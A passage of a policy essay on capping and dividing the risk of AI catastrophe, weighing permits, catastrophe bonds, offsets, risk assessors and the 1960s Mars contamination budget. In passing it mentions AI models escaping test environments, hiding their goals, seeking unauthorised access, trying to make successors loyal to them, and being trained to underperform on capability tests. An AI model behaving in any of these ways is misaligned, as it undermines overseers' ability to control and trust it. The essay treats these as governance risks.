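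The multiplier also means that capping the number of permits no longer fixes the total amount of compute. With 100 permits available, developers could use 200 units of compute if they were all very safe, but only 50 if they were all careless. If the multiplier measured the hazard per unit of compute exactly, the permits would be shares of a hazard budget. Compute would be easier to count, but the regulator would still need someone to estimate hazard, and a mistake in the multiplier would directly affect the total risk.

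Christoph concedes much of this. "Compute is not harm," he writes, and he sees permits as one layer among several, alongside evaluations and incident reports. He expects it to be hard to decide which runs are high-stakes. Developers might split a large run into small ones to stay below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on companies. He still thinks an imperfect price is better than none, and points to banks, which must hold more capital against riskier loans.

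The banking example is less reassuring than he suggests. Before the 2008 crisis, US rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated mortgage bonds than against the mortgages themselves. Banks bought many of these bonds, and some were far riskier than their ratings implied. Developers would have the same reason to look for risks that evaluators had underestimated.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for *inference*, the computing that a finished model does for its users. They leave out training because they think a general cap would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Their permits also have a different purpose, which is to make AI companies waste less electricity and to help small companies and academics compete with large companies.

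They model a company that gains less and less from each extra unit of compute. If compute costs a per unit, and a number k describes how quickly the gains shrink, the company uses

x = (k / a)^(1/(k + 1))

units. If it also has to give up a permit worth b for each unit, it uses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, for example, the company uses 10 units if there are no permits and 5 if b is 0.03. The formula doesn't include the number of free permits the company receives, so that number doesn't affect how much it uses, which is Montgomery's result for a single company. Efficient companies would have permits left over and could sell them to wasteful rivals.

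The scheme is closer to a tradable efficiency standard than to a carbon budget. Each company's free permits depend on its compute use multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per calculation. If every company doubled its compute, each would eventually get twice as many permits, so the scheme has no firm cap, despite its name. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, but efficient companies also need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

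Efficiency could even make catastrophe more likely, by letting developers build and run more capable models on the same hardware. Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had limited access to the best American chips and found ways to match leading models with much less compute. They see this as proof that scarcity encourages efficiency. It is also evidence that a compute cap meant to limit danger will become less effective unless the regulator keeps lowering it.

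The two proposals also cover different dangers. Christoph's scheme requires a permit for training, which limits what Gan calls the step hazard of building a stronger model, but a developer could then run a dangerous model for years without another permit. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme requires a permit for inference, which limits part of what Gan calls the state hazard of running a model, but a developer could train a dangerous model without a permit.

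### Auctioning the hazard

Suppose a regulator auctioned the whole 5% risk budget instead of compute, dividing its cumulative hazard of 0.051 into lots of 0.001. Developer X expects a profit of $90 billion from a model with a cumulative hazard of 0.03. Developer Z, which is more careful, expects $10 billion from one with a hazard of 0.002. X can afford to pay $3 billion a lot and Z can afford $5 billion, so Z wins. The best case for trading in risk is that the auction favours whoever earns the most per unit of hazard, and X could compete by making its model safer.

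That result depends on X estimating its profits correctly. If its managers overestimate them at $300 billion, they will bid up to $10 billion per lot and win. Bids also reflect private profit, so a developer that expected to take over its rivals' customers could outbid one that expected to cure a disease and give the cure away.

Trading also depends on assessors getting the hazard right. If they rate X's hazard at 0.01 when it is really 0.03, X needs a third as many lots and can pay $9 billion for each. If X bought the whole budget on that rating, the real risk would be about 14%. Permits tend to go to developers whose hazard has been underestimated, because they can outbid equally profitable rivals. Power stations have the same incentive to find a meter that reads too low, but an inspector can compare the meter with the fuel bills.

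X might also buy every permit that Y and Z hold. The total assessed risk would still be 5%. Putting all the hazard in one project would not change the expected risk if assessors were as likely to overestimate hazards as to underestimate them. But a project that can afford everyone's permits is more likely to be one whose hazard the assessors have underestimated, and there would be no other projects whose overestimated hazards might offset the error. Governments could limit how many permits one developer may hold, though this would lose some of the savings from trade. One advantage of a single buyer is that X would have no competitors left to race.

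The price of a permit would show how much profit developers could make from one more unit of permitted hazard. It wouldn't show how dangerous AI is, although people sometimes hope a market would. The European carbon price similarly shows what it costs to avoid a tonne of CO2, but reflects little of the damage a tonne does. Bets on extinction wouldn't reveal the danger either, because anyone who bet that it would happen could never collect.

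### Fines and deposits

A European company that hands in too few emissions permits pays a fine of at least €100 for each tonne not covered and must also make up the shortfall the next year. Both penalties work because the company, the regulator and the atmosphere still exist after the violation.

If a developer takes twice the risk it has permits for and everyone dies, nobody can fine it. Suppose developer X can raise its profit by $20 billion by taking an extra 1% risk of extinction. A $1 trillion fine imposed after an extinction would not deter it, and neither would a larger one. Regulators would have to punish excess risk before it did any harm, based on assessors' estimates. X's lawyers would then dispute the estimate, perhaps for years.

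Bornstein and Bedi mention collecting the money early through a deposit, like the one on a bottle. A developer would pay it before building a model and get it back with interest if the model had caused no safety problems after a set time. One year after Michigan introduced bottle deposits, the return rate reached 95%.

A deposit ensures that a bankrupt developer can pay for a serious accident, but it does little to prevent extinction, because losing the money would not matter to owners who had died. It would work better if the developer lost part of the deposit for each near miss, such as a model escaping its test environment without doing damage, but this would also give the developer a reason to hide near misses.

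### Could a developer earn credit for making the world safer?

A developer might want to offset its AI risk by reducing another risk. Suppose X's AI could design vaccines that would cut the cumulative hazard of a civilisation-ending pandemic by 0.02. X asks to add that amount to its AI risk budget, arguing that the world would be no worse off overall.

The regulator would have to ask what would have happened without X. If Y would have designed the same vaccines a year later, X has removed only a year's worth of pandemic risk. If X, Y and Z all apply for credit for the same vaccines, they could together claim 0.06 for a risk that fell by only 0.02. A forest inspector can at least visit the trees, but nobody can check whether a pandemic that didn't happen would have killed everyone.

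If AI offsets were as unreliable as the carbon credits in the study by Probst and colleagues, a claimed hazard reduction of 0.02 would really be about 0.003. A regulator who accepted the claim would let developers use 0.071 of hazard instead of 0.051. Net hazard would then be about 0.068, which means a 6.6% chance of catastrophe instead of the 5% limit.

Credits for defensive work could create the same problem seen at the Russian factories. A developer that earned credit for defending power grids against AI hackers would benefit from having more AI hackers to defend against. It might oppose limits on rivals' hacking tools, or release a capable hacking model and then claim credit for the protection it sold.

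A regulator could still count such benefits when it sets the total, or pay for vaccines that work. Giving a developer a larger risk allowance is different because it permits a new danger now in exchange for a reduction that people can only estimate. If governments did allow it, they could copy the EU's approach to CO2 removal. The European Commission would let companies use only certified, permanent removals inside the EU, in limited amounts, and someone would be liable if the CO2 leaked out again. An AI regulator could likewise give credit only for defences that already exist, and much less than the developer claims.

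### Catastrophe bonds

A tax or a permit makes a developer pay for danger even if nothing goes wrong, while a *catastrophe bond* provides money for the damage if something does. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, which keeps it in safe assets, and receive high yearly payments in return. If the disaster happens, the fund uses their money to pay for the losses.

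AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, because ordinary insurers have no history of large AI accidents to base prices on, and the losses from one accident could exceed any single insurer's capital. The developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. Governments could require developers to issue these bonds to get a licence.

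The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new and uncertain, they would want to be paid 10% to 14% a year, which is the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. According to the article, mandates and growing confidence could raise the fund to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

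The contract has to state exactly what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above some threshold, can be confirmed quickly but may not be a real disaster. The contract could also pay out when AI losses across the whole industry pass a certain amount, but then careful developers share the consequences of others' carelessness. AI Frontiers suggests combining these triggers, for instance by setting the money aside when a measurable event occurs and paying it after a court confirms who was liable.

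These bonds solve the collection problem for survivable disasters, because the money is in the fund before anything happens. But the incentive looks weak at the proposed size. A developer with a $100 million share of the fund would save about $4 million a year by moving from the highest rate to the lowest. AI Frontiers says that leading labs already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety and compliance, so $4 million would hardly affect their plans. Even at the upper estimate of $500 million, the whole fund would cover only half the minimum damage that counts as catastrophic under Anthropic's draft legislation.

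AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might, but investors could also avoid the bonds because a large AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time.

A successful sale would be even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. An investor who expected a 1% chance of a survivable disaster and a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone would set a price only for the 1%, since it wouldn't matter who owned the money after extinction. The bonds also don't limit the total risk, because any number of developers could issue them. AI Frontiers expects the safety index to reduce the chance of extinction by rewarding good practice in general. That works to the extent that the same precautions prevent both kinds of disaster. Better security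 against thieves probably helps with both, but a filter that stops criminals from asking a model how to attack a power grid does nothing about a model that is hiding its own goals.

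## Have nations ever divided a probability of irreversible harm?

Nations have divided a probability of irreversible harm at least once. In the 1960s they agreed to limit the probability that spacecraft would contaminate Mars with microbes from Earth, and they divided that probability among the United States, the Soviet Union and all other countries. This risk budget lasted until 1984.

Biologists wanted to know whether Mars had life of its own, and microbes from Earth could ruin the search by multiplying there first. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, gave the example of a single microbe that reproduced unchecked once a month. In less than a decade, its descendants would be about as numerous in Martian soil as microbes are in Earth's, and nobody would be able to remove them.

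### From no microbes to one chance in a thousand

In 1959 NASA decided to sterilise every spacecraft that might hit another world. Taken literally, that meant killing every microbe on board. Even hospital sterilisation doesn't achieve that, as Meltzer (2011) points out in *When Biospheres Collide*. Heat kills microbes but can also damage electronics, and when several of NASA's Ranger probes to the Moon failed, some people partly blamed sterilisation.

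The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman asked instead how small a risk would be small enough. They assumed that biologists would need 1,200 experiments on Mars, carried by about 60 landers, and that another 30 spacecraft would fly past the planet or orbit it. They wanted a 99.9% chance of finishing the experiments before anyone contaminated Mars. That left a total risk of 0.1%, which is roughly

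(landers × live microbes released by each × chance that a microbe grows and spreads) + (other spacecraft × chance that each hits Mars by accident)

Sagan and Coleman split the 0.1% equally between the two brackets and put the chance that a microbe would grow at 1 in 100. With 30 flybys and orbiters, each could have at most about a 1 in 60,000 chance of hitting the planet.

In May 1964 a study group of COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, met in Florence to set limits. Each member present gave a best estimate for every number in the formula, but the Soviet member was ill and missed the discussion. COSPAR then recommended that any spacecraft meant to land should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one live microbe. An unsterilised flyby or orbiter should have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet.

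These limits didn't fit the number of flights that could be expected. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, written under a NASA contract, calculated that the landers' half of the risk would cover 555 launches, while the other half would cover only about 17 flybys and orbiters. If 30 spacecraft of each kind flew in the next decade, which the critique described as more reasonable, the limit for landers could be 20 times looser, but the limit for flybys and orbiters should be stricter.

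In 1969 COSPAR adopted a limit on the total itself. It set a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 that spacecraft would contaminate a given planet during the "period of biological exploration", which would end in 1988. (A COSPAR subcommittee had already recommended this limit in 1966, and accounts differ on when it took effect.)

The budget could have an end date because contamination would do much less harm once biologists had their answer. Not everyone accepted this. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, noted that people might one day want to make Mars habitable with specially bred plants, and that stray microbes from Earth could outcompete those plants. But they didn't want to give up much to protect that possibility without a better idea of what it was worth.

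### How nations divided the total

Until 1966 COSPAR set the limits for individual missions. After that, it gave each nation a share and left the nation to divide it. Meltzer lists the shares:

| Nation | Maximum probability of contaminating a planet | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.00044 | 44% |
| Soviet Union | 0.00044 | 44% |
| All other nations together | 0.00012 | 12% |

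This division is closer to grandfathering than to the fairer rules for dividing carbon. The two countries already sending spacecraft to the planets got nearly everything, and the rest of the world got a small reserve for newcomers. An equal per capita rule would have given the United States about 6% of the total, or a probability of 0.00006, which was too little for one of the two Viking spacecraft it sent to Mars in 1975.

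But the superpowers got equal shares, unlike in strict grandfathering, regardless of how many spacecraft each had launched or how dirty the spacecraft had been, so neither could gain a larger share by having been careless.

NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among missions, according to the type of spacecraft and the number of similar flights to come. Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, lists the results. Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, had an allowance of 0.000045, and each Viking had 0.0001. Hall says that the method generally favoured flybys and orbiters over landers. A flyby could often meet its limit with reliable steering, while a lander needed expensive decontamination. (Controllers would first aim a spacecraft to miss the planet by hundreds or thousands of kilometres, then correct its course in steps. If they lost contact early, it would sail past.)

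According to Meltzer, NASA originally gave the two Vikings a risk allowance of 0.000072 each. It raised their combined allowance from 0.000144 to 0.0002 because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had succeeded. This looks like the refilling budget that LessWrong users argued about in 2016. If the Mariners had been safer than their allowances required, NASA was only transferring the unused part to the Vikings. If it returned the Mariners' allowance because they turned out to have missed Mars, the programme's total risk exceeded the original limit by up to about 1 in 18,000.

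### The sum for one spacecraft

To show that a mission stayed within its allowance, engineers multiplied a chain of estimates. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) sets out one version:

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

- P_c is the probability that the mission contaminates the planet.
- N₀ is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation.
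- R is the fraction that sterilisation leaves alive.
- P_S is the chance that a microbe survives the flight and the entry into the atmosphere.
- P_I is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, which is close to 1 for a lander.
- P_R is the chance that the microbe gets out of the spacecraft.
- P_g is the chance that it then grows on Mars.

The standard for a Viking lander allowed 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces after careful cleaning. Baking the lander then reduced the number by a factor of 10,000, to 30. Suppose that one spore in ten survives the journey and one in ten of those gets out. In 1970 an advisory board of the US National Academy of Sciences had put the chance of growth at 1 in 10,000. The sum is then

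30 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00003

which is less than a third of Viking's allowance of 0.0001.

(Strictly, the product is the expected number of microbes that start growing. Like cumulative hazard, it is close to the probability only while it is small.)

Engineers could test some of the terms. They put measured numbers of bacteria into rocket engines, fired the engines and counted the survivors. They also shot tiny particles at contaminated pieces of spacecraft to see how many microbes would break loose. But Meltzer reports that even estimates of the starting number of microbes on a lander like Viking, including those sealed inside it, ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion. That difference alone added more than 20 hours to the baking time the lander might need.

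The chance that a microbe would grow on Mars was far harder to test, because nobody could reproduce the places where it might land. The table repeats the calculation with three published estimates, keeping everything else the same.

| Estimated chance that a microbe grows | Lander after baking (30 spores) | Same lander without baking (300,000 spores) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (Sagan and Coleman, 1965) | 0.003, over the limit | near certain contamination |
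| 1 in 10,000 (1970) | 0.00003, within the limit | 0.26, over the limit |
| 1 in 10 billion (1978, for most of the surface) | 3 × 10⁻¹¹, within the limit | 3 × 10⁻⁷, within the limit |

Viking would not have been clean enough under the 1965 estimate, even after baking, but under the 1978 estimate NASA could have skipped the baking and still used less than 1% of the allowance.

### The argument from Soviet practice

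When rivals share a limit, each has an excuse to exceed it if the other may already have used it up. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched the Mars probe Zond 2, which may have hit the planet, and Western scientists didn't know how well it had been sterilised. Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967), in *Planetary Contamination II*, argued that American precautions couldn't reduce the risk that Soviet missions had already caused or would cause, and could only avoid adding much to it. They proposed that COSPAR estimate how many live microbes Soviet spacecraft had delivered or soon would, then let the US contribute a fixed fraction of that number. They compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests, where each country's policy also depends on what others do.

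The proposal would have made American missions cheaper and quicker. Like the later marginal-risk clauses in AI developers' safety policies, its standard for American contamination depended on how much a rival was already causing.

Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg replied in the same year, comparing Mars to a dry forest where the person ahead of you has thrown a lighted match. That match may go out, so it doesn't entitle you to throw more, especially if you are looking for the driest spots. A probe that crashes by accident probably hits an ordinary part of Mars, but a lander searching for life goes where life is most likely to grow.

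They also thought that a fixed ratio reflected a misunderstanding of quarantine's purpose, which was "not an immigration policy". A country can decide to admit a tenth as many migrants as its neighbour, but a single microbe is enough to contaminate a planet if it multiplies.

Sagan and colleagues accepted that possible Soviet contamination made American precautions less valuable, but only in proportion to its probability. If there was a 10% chance that Zond 2 had already contaminated Mars, American precautions would still do 90% as much good. This seems the right way to treat a rival's past risk. The case for relaxing the rules is strong only when the harm has almost certainly happened already, and Murray, Davies and Eckman hadn't shown that.

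Sagan and colleagues also hoped that strict American practice would make Soviet engineers more careful, and expected the rival proposal to make them less careful. They suggested that the US would protect Mars better by sending the Soviet Union batteries that could withstand sterilisation. COSPAR's final shares didn't follow the proposal of Murray, Davies and Eckman, because the American share was fixed rather than growing with Soviet contamination.

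Nobody could force either country to stay within its share. *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (Tennen, 2002) describes COSPAR's requirements as scientific self-regulation without the force of law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did bind its members to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds, but it set no numerical limit.

### Why the budget ended

The National Research Council reports that estimates of the chance of growth varied by as much as a factor of ten billion between 1964 and 1978.

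Some of the change reflected real discoveries. The Viking landers found no liquid water or organic matter in the soil, which seemed to contain a chemical that would destroy organic matter. But much of the change was still guesswork. In 1978 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote that the "assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate". The committee then reluctantly recommended numbers, because NASA's rules required them.

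According to *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981), the committee thought that Earth microbes had no chance of growing on Jupiter, Saturn or the planets beyond. It proposed a probability of growth below 1 in 100 trillion only so that NASA could complete the calculation, and every mission passed easily. The committee still recommended building the spacecraft in clean rooms, which the calculation didn't require.

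Barengoltz and colleagues also objected that each mission's allowance depended on how many more missions planners expected. If planners expect 60 landers to share a risk of 0.0005, each gets about 0.000008. If they expect two, each gets 0.00025, 30 times as much. By 1988, when the period of biological exploration was due to end, the United States had landed only the two Vikings on Mars. Planners who forecast too many missions had required more precautions of each one than the total risk limit called for. If they had forecast too few, the early missions would have left too little of the allowed risk for later ones.

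None of the superpowers' main reasons for changing the policy concerned how nations had shared the total, so they seem to have found the division much easier to accept than the calculations.

In 1984 COSPAR replaced the budget with categories that depend on where a mission is going and what it will do there. Missions to places of no biological interest have no requirements, while Mars landers have strict ones. Under a later revision, a lander may carry as many spores as Viking did before baking, unless it is looking for life, in which case it must be as clean as Viking was after baking.

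These rules are easier to follow, because engineers can count spores without first agreeing on how well they would grow. But the National Research Council notes that requiring a Viking level of cleanliness still implies some assumption about the chance of growth. And according to Tennen, the new rules removed the overall limit completely. COSPAR had replaced the budget with a limit on each mission, so ten landers that each meet the standard carry about ten times the risk of one, and no nation has a total that it could exceed.

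### Why this was easier than dividing AI risk

Two governments launched nearly all the planetary missions of the 1960s and 1970s, and each controlled its own rockets. COSPAR could satisfy both by giving them equal shares of the allowed contamination risk, and still leave some for other countries. Frontier AI has more developers, most of them private companies, and a government that accepted a national share would have to make its own companies divide it.

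There was also almost no money to make on Mars. Sterilisation took some of the superpowers' time and public money, but no company lost customers because it delayed a lander. Even so, Murray, Davies and Eckman wanted looser rules, partly to save money and time. AI developers have far stronger reasons to make the same argument.

*Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) attributes decades of effective policy partly to favourable scientific, political and economic conditions. It predicts that the biggest disruption will come from new kinds of mission, including human missions to Mars and sample-return missions.

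Experts' estimates of AI risk also differ widely, and the disagreement would probably cause more trouble than it did over microbial growth. Viking gave scientists measurements from Mars, which showed that the planet was drier and harsher than they had expected, so they could relax the rules. An AI developer can't safely test in the same way whether a model would cause a catastrophe.

The largest difference is in what people stood to lose. If a spacecraft had contaminated Mars, biologists would have lost an irreplaceable chance to study life there or show that there was none. That would have been a serious harm, but nobody on Earth would have died, so nations without space programmes had little reason to dispute 12% of the risk.

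Scientists treated the reverse danger differently. A spacecraft returning from Mars might bring back an organism that could harm life on Earth. Levinthal and colleagues asked whose gains and risks should count when a few astronauts might face certain death and everyone else an unknown danger. They wanted an international agreement not to bring samples back until scientists knew enough to decide rationally.

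For such missions, Barengoltz and colleagues proposed an absolute ban on crashing into Earth, sterilisation of any returning equipment that had touched the planet, and sealed containers for unsterilised samples. Engineers would still have to decide what chance of a broken seal they could accept. But the proposal did not divide the probability of infecting Earth among nations. Infecting Earth resembles an AI catastrophe much more than contaminating Mars does.

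## Who would set the total, measure its use and enforce it?

COSPAR could not force any country to stay within its share of the risk of contaminating Mars. That lack of enforcement was tolerable when the worst outcome was a ruined search for life. For an AI catastrophe, governments would need someone with the authority to set the total risk allowed, someone to estimate each developer's use of it, and someone who could stop any developer that exceeded its share.

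### Choosing the total

Governments negotiated the temperature limits in the Paris Agreement, though the limits can look like scientific findings. The economist William Nordhaus suggested 2°C as a rough boundary in the 1970s, because more warming would take the climate outside its range over the past hundred thousand years. European environment ministers adopted the number in 1996. Small island states, some of which could lose most of their land to the sea, pressed for 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris conference put both numbers in the agreement. The conference then asked the IPCC to study what 1.5°C would involve, and the IPCC published its report three years later, in 2018.

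Campos and colleagues want regulators to choose the acceptable level of AI risk through a democratic process, which they say is common in other high-risk industries.

A regulator could base its limit on existing standards for aviation or nuclear power. The US aviation standard allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a regulator could apply the same limit to every hour that a developer operates. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for people living near a reactor, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Americans have roughly a six in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the same rule would limit a person's risk of death from AI to about six in ten million a year.

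The table applies these standards to three developers over an 18-month takeoff.

| Standard | Total risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% of the risk of accidental death | about 1 in a million |
| One in a billion per developer per hour | about 1 in 25,000 |
| AI Futures Project's example for the US | about 40% |
| No limit (same example) | 75% |

The 40% risk is about 10,000 times the aviation figure, even though a plane crash kills a few hundred people at most. The AI Futures Project thinks 40% is the lowest risk the US could reach by acting alone while staying ahead of China. It doesn't claim that anyone would find that risk acceptable.

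A regulator that limits risk to what people would accept may conclude that nobody should build the most dangerous models yet. If it instead aims for the lowest achievable risk, it will always permit some development, however dangerous. For example, a country that meets a 40% target still has a 40% chance of losing control of AI, even if it has done as well as its circumstances allow.

What is achievable also depends on whose behaviour you take as fixed. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could gain about a year alone, while an agreement with China could gain years or even decades. Negotiators might therefore lower the 40%, but they would have less reason to try if a regulator had written it into law as the acceptable risk.

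Climate policy has recently had the same problem. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with an emissions path that would meet the Paris goals. Its old path for 1.5°C assumed that deep cuts began in 2020, which they didn't. According to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the new path assumes that they began in 2025. It lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C and gives about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. If countries fully carry out their pledges, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, their emissions in 2035 will exceed the new path by 16 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. They would have exceeded the old path by 25 billion, so changing the path removed more than a third of the gap.

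The new path is more useful to a minister because starting in 2020 is no longer possible. An unreachable limit also gives weak incentives, since a developer at 10,000 times the limit gains nothing by getting down to 5,000 times. A regulator probably needs both an achievable target for this year's rules and an acceptable target to show people how far those rules fall short.

### Counting tonnes

Countries mostly calculate their CO2 emissions instead of measuring them at the chimney. For a fuel that burns completely, the sum is

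emissions = tonnes of fuel × energy per tonne × CO2 per unit of energy

Burning a million tonnes of ordinary hard coal in a power station emits about 2.4 million tonnes of CO2, because the coal contains about 25.8 million gigajoules of energy and each gigajoule releases about 95 kg of the gas. The owner can't change this ratio, so an inspector can check the owner's figures against the mine's sales and the railway's freight records. In the EU's carbon market, independent verifiers check each plant's report every year. International teams of experts review the national totals that countries submit to the UN.

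Emissions data can still contain large errors. In 2015 China's statistics agency revised its figures for past coal use, raising the figure for 2012 by about 17%. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives total greenhouse gas emissions as 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, about 0.16 billion less than in 2024, but the uncertainty was too large for UNEP to say whether emissions had really fallen. Even so, nobody disputes the order of magnitude of the total.

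### Assessors inside the companies

For AI, the AI Futures Project proposes that the government appoint several independent risk assessors and require developers to give them the same access employees have. Each assessor would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company.

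Assessors with this access could consider precautions that a simpler rule would leave out. For example, if a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, the company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model. The company could also plan for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected, and show the assessors that its managers would follow the plan.

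The project raises serious doubts about its own proposal. Companies would press assessors to find them safe, and an institution that can resist this pressure is hard to build. Assessors who look only at the near future may give companies too little credit for long-term safety research. A government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the assessor's judgment was biased. A badly run scheme could also crowd out rules that are harder to game.

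The assessors would also need to agree on what counts as an AI takeover, which would probably happen in steps. The project's example thresholds range from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. A late threshold is easier to agree on, but governments may have lost the power to intervene well before the world reaches it.

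Checking an assessor's accuracy would also be hard. Suppose one assessor puts a company's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1% a month and another puts it at 5%. The chance of a year without catastrophe is 89% if the first is right and 54% if the second is, so a quiet year would make the first only slightly more credible. A better test would be to have assessors predict more frequent events, such as how many times a company will catch its models seeking access they shouldn't have, though skill at predicting small incidents may not carry over to catastrophes.

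Some people think even a poor estimate of risk is worth having. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers should estimate the total risk they impose, including from dangers they haven't thought of, and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They want estimates of the chance that a company will fail to foresee, detect or contain a dangerous ability. They would welcome disputes over the numbers, since at present there are none to dispute. The scientists who objected to guessed probabilities for Mars took the opposite view.

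Collman and colleagues seem right about disclosure, but a guess that is good enough to start an argument may be too unreliable for deciding how many months a company can operate.

### How far the estimate changes a share

When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in 2025 put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. The AI Futures Project's example uses 75%.

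These numbers describe different events over different periods. But suppose four assessors gave them as estimates for the same 18-month takeoff at full speed, with the hazard spread evenly, and governments had set a 5% limit.

| Estimate | Cumulative hazard | How long a 5% budget lasts | Cut in hazard needed to finish within it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.051 | 18 months | none |
| 10% | 0.105 | 9 months | by half |
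| 25% | 0.288 | 3 months | by 82% |
| 75% | 1.386 | 20 days | by 96% |

The times are the same for a single developer whose share of the budget matches its share of the hazard. The same share therefore permits 27 times as much development under the lowest estimate as under the highest. Switching between rules for dividing a 5% budget among developers X, Y and Z changed a developer's share by a factor of about seven at most. A developer could therefore gain much more by getting the estimate lowered than by winning the argument over which rule is fair.

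Averaging doesn't remove the problem. With equal weights, the average of the four estimates is about 29%, and the budget lasts less than three months. If the government used the median instead, 17.5%, the budget would last almost five months. If the assessor who said 75% were replaced by one who said 10%, the average would fall to 12.5% and the budget would last seven months. Replacing the assessor who said 5% with one who said 1% would hardly change the average. Companies would therefore have a strong interest in who sat on the panel, and above all in removing the member with the highest estimate.

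(Averaging month by month gives yet another answer. If the weights never change, the four assessors' average hazard adds up to 0.458 over the 18 months, which is a 37% risk instead of 29%. The gap arises because each month without a catastrophe should shift a little weight towards the less worried assessors.)

### Compute as a stand-in

A regulator could avoid this argument by limiting compute. Frontier AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which a few companies make, and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government but set no cap. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

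Compute could be regulated through permits or through minimum shares for particular uses. In the AI Futures Project's example of minimum shares, companies must use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so the project would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would be paying for research its rivals could copy. The project also thinks corruption would be easier to catch under such a rule, because a company either used its chips as it said or didn't.

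An hour of computing carries no fixed amount of hazard, whereas a tonne of coal always releases about the same amount of CO2. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, then after three years an unchanged cap would allow a model that once needed eight times as much compute. The AI Futures Project wants companies to have a reason to choose a safer type of AI even if it needs ten times the compute. A cap on compute would discourage that choice, because the safer model would use up ten times as much of the allowance.

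Compute rules also tend to slow development too early. The project finds that fixed shares add most of their delay while models are still fairly weak, when an extra month is worth less. Gan points out that a compute rule fixes when models arrive and lets the risk vary with how productive safety research turns out to be, while a hazard ceiling fixes the risk and lets the dates vary. A regulator can therefore be confident that companies are obeying a compute rule without knowing how much danger they are creating.

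Regulators could adjust the shares using tests of what models can do. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests, although according to the project, auditors could probably detect this. Collman and colleagues point out the more basic limitation that a test shows the least a model can do, since someone may later get it to do more.

### Binding limits and voluntary pledges

The Kyoto Protocol gave rich countries legally binding limits for 2008–2012. Canada's limit was 6% below its 1990 emissions, but by 2010 it was emitting about 17% more than in 1990. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period. In December 2011 Canada announced it was leaving, and its environment minister said meeting the target would have cost about C$14 billion. The exit took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the 2008–2012 period ended.

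The penalty was weak even for countries that stayed. It came out of their allowance for the next period, and each country had to agree to that allowance before it became binding. A country that expected a penalty could ask for a larger allowance.

The Paris Agreement brought in many more countries by letting them choose their own targets. They must report on their progress, but they face no penalty for missing a target, and the committee that oversees compliance must be "non-punitive". Countries were due to submit targets for 2035 by February 2025, but 104 of the 180 parties with active pledges had done so by the end of March 2026, according to PBL's *The new NDCs for 2035*.

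The pledged cuts are too small to meet the goal. Carbon Brief reports that if countries kept all their pledges, emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, while UNEP's new path requires a 45% fall. If CO2 emissions fell by 15% in a straight line, countries would emit nearly 390 billion tonnes over those ten years, three times the remaining budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

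Countries can also leave the Paris Agreement. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the US withdrawal in January 2026 would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. Five years of emissions at current levels add roughly the same amount to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

### What AI rules now require

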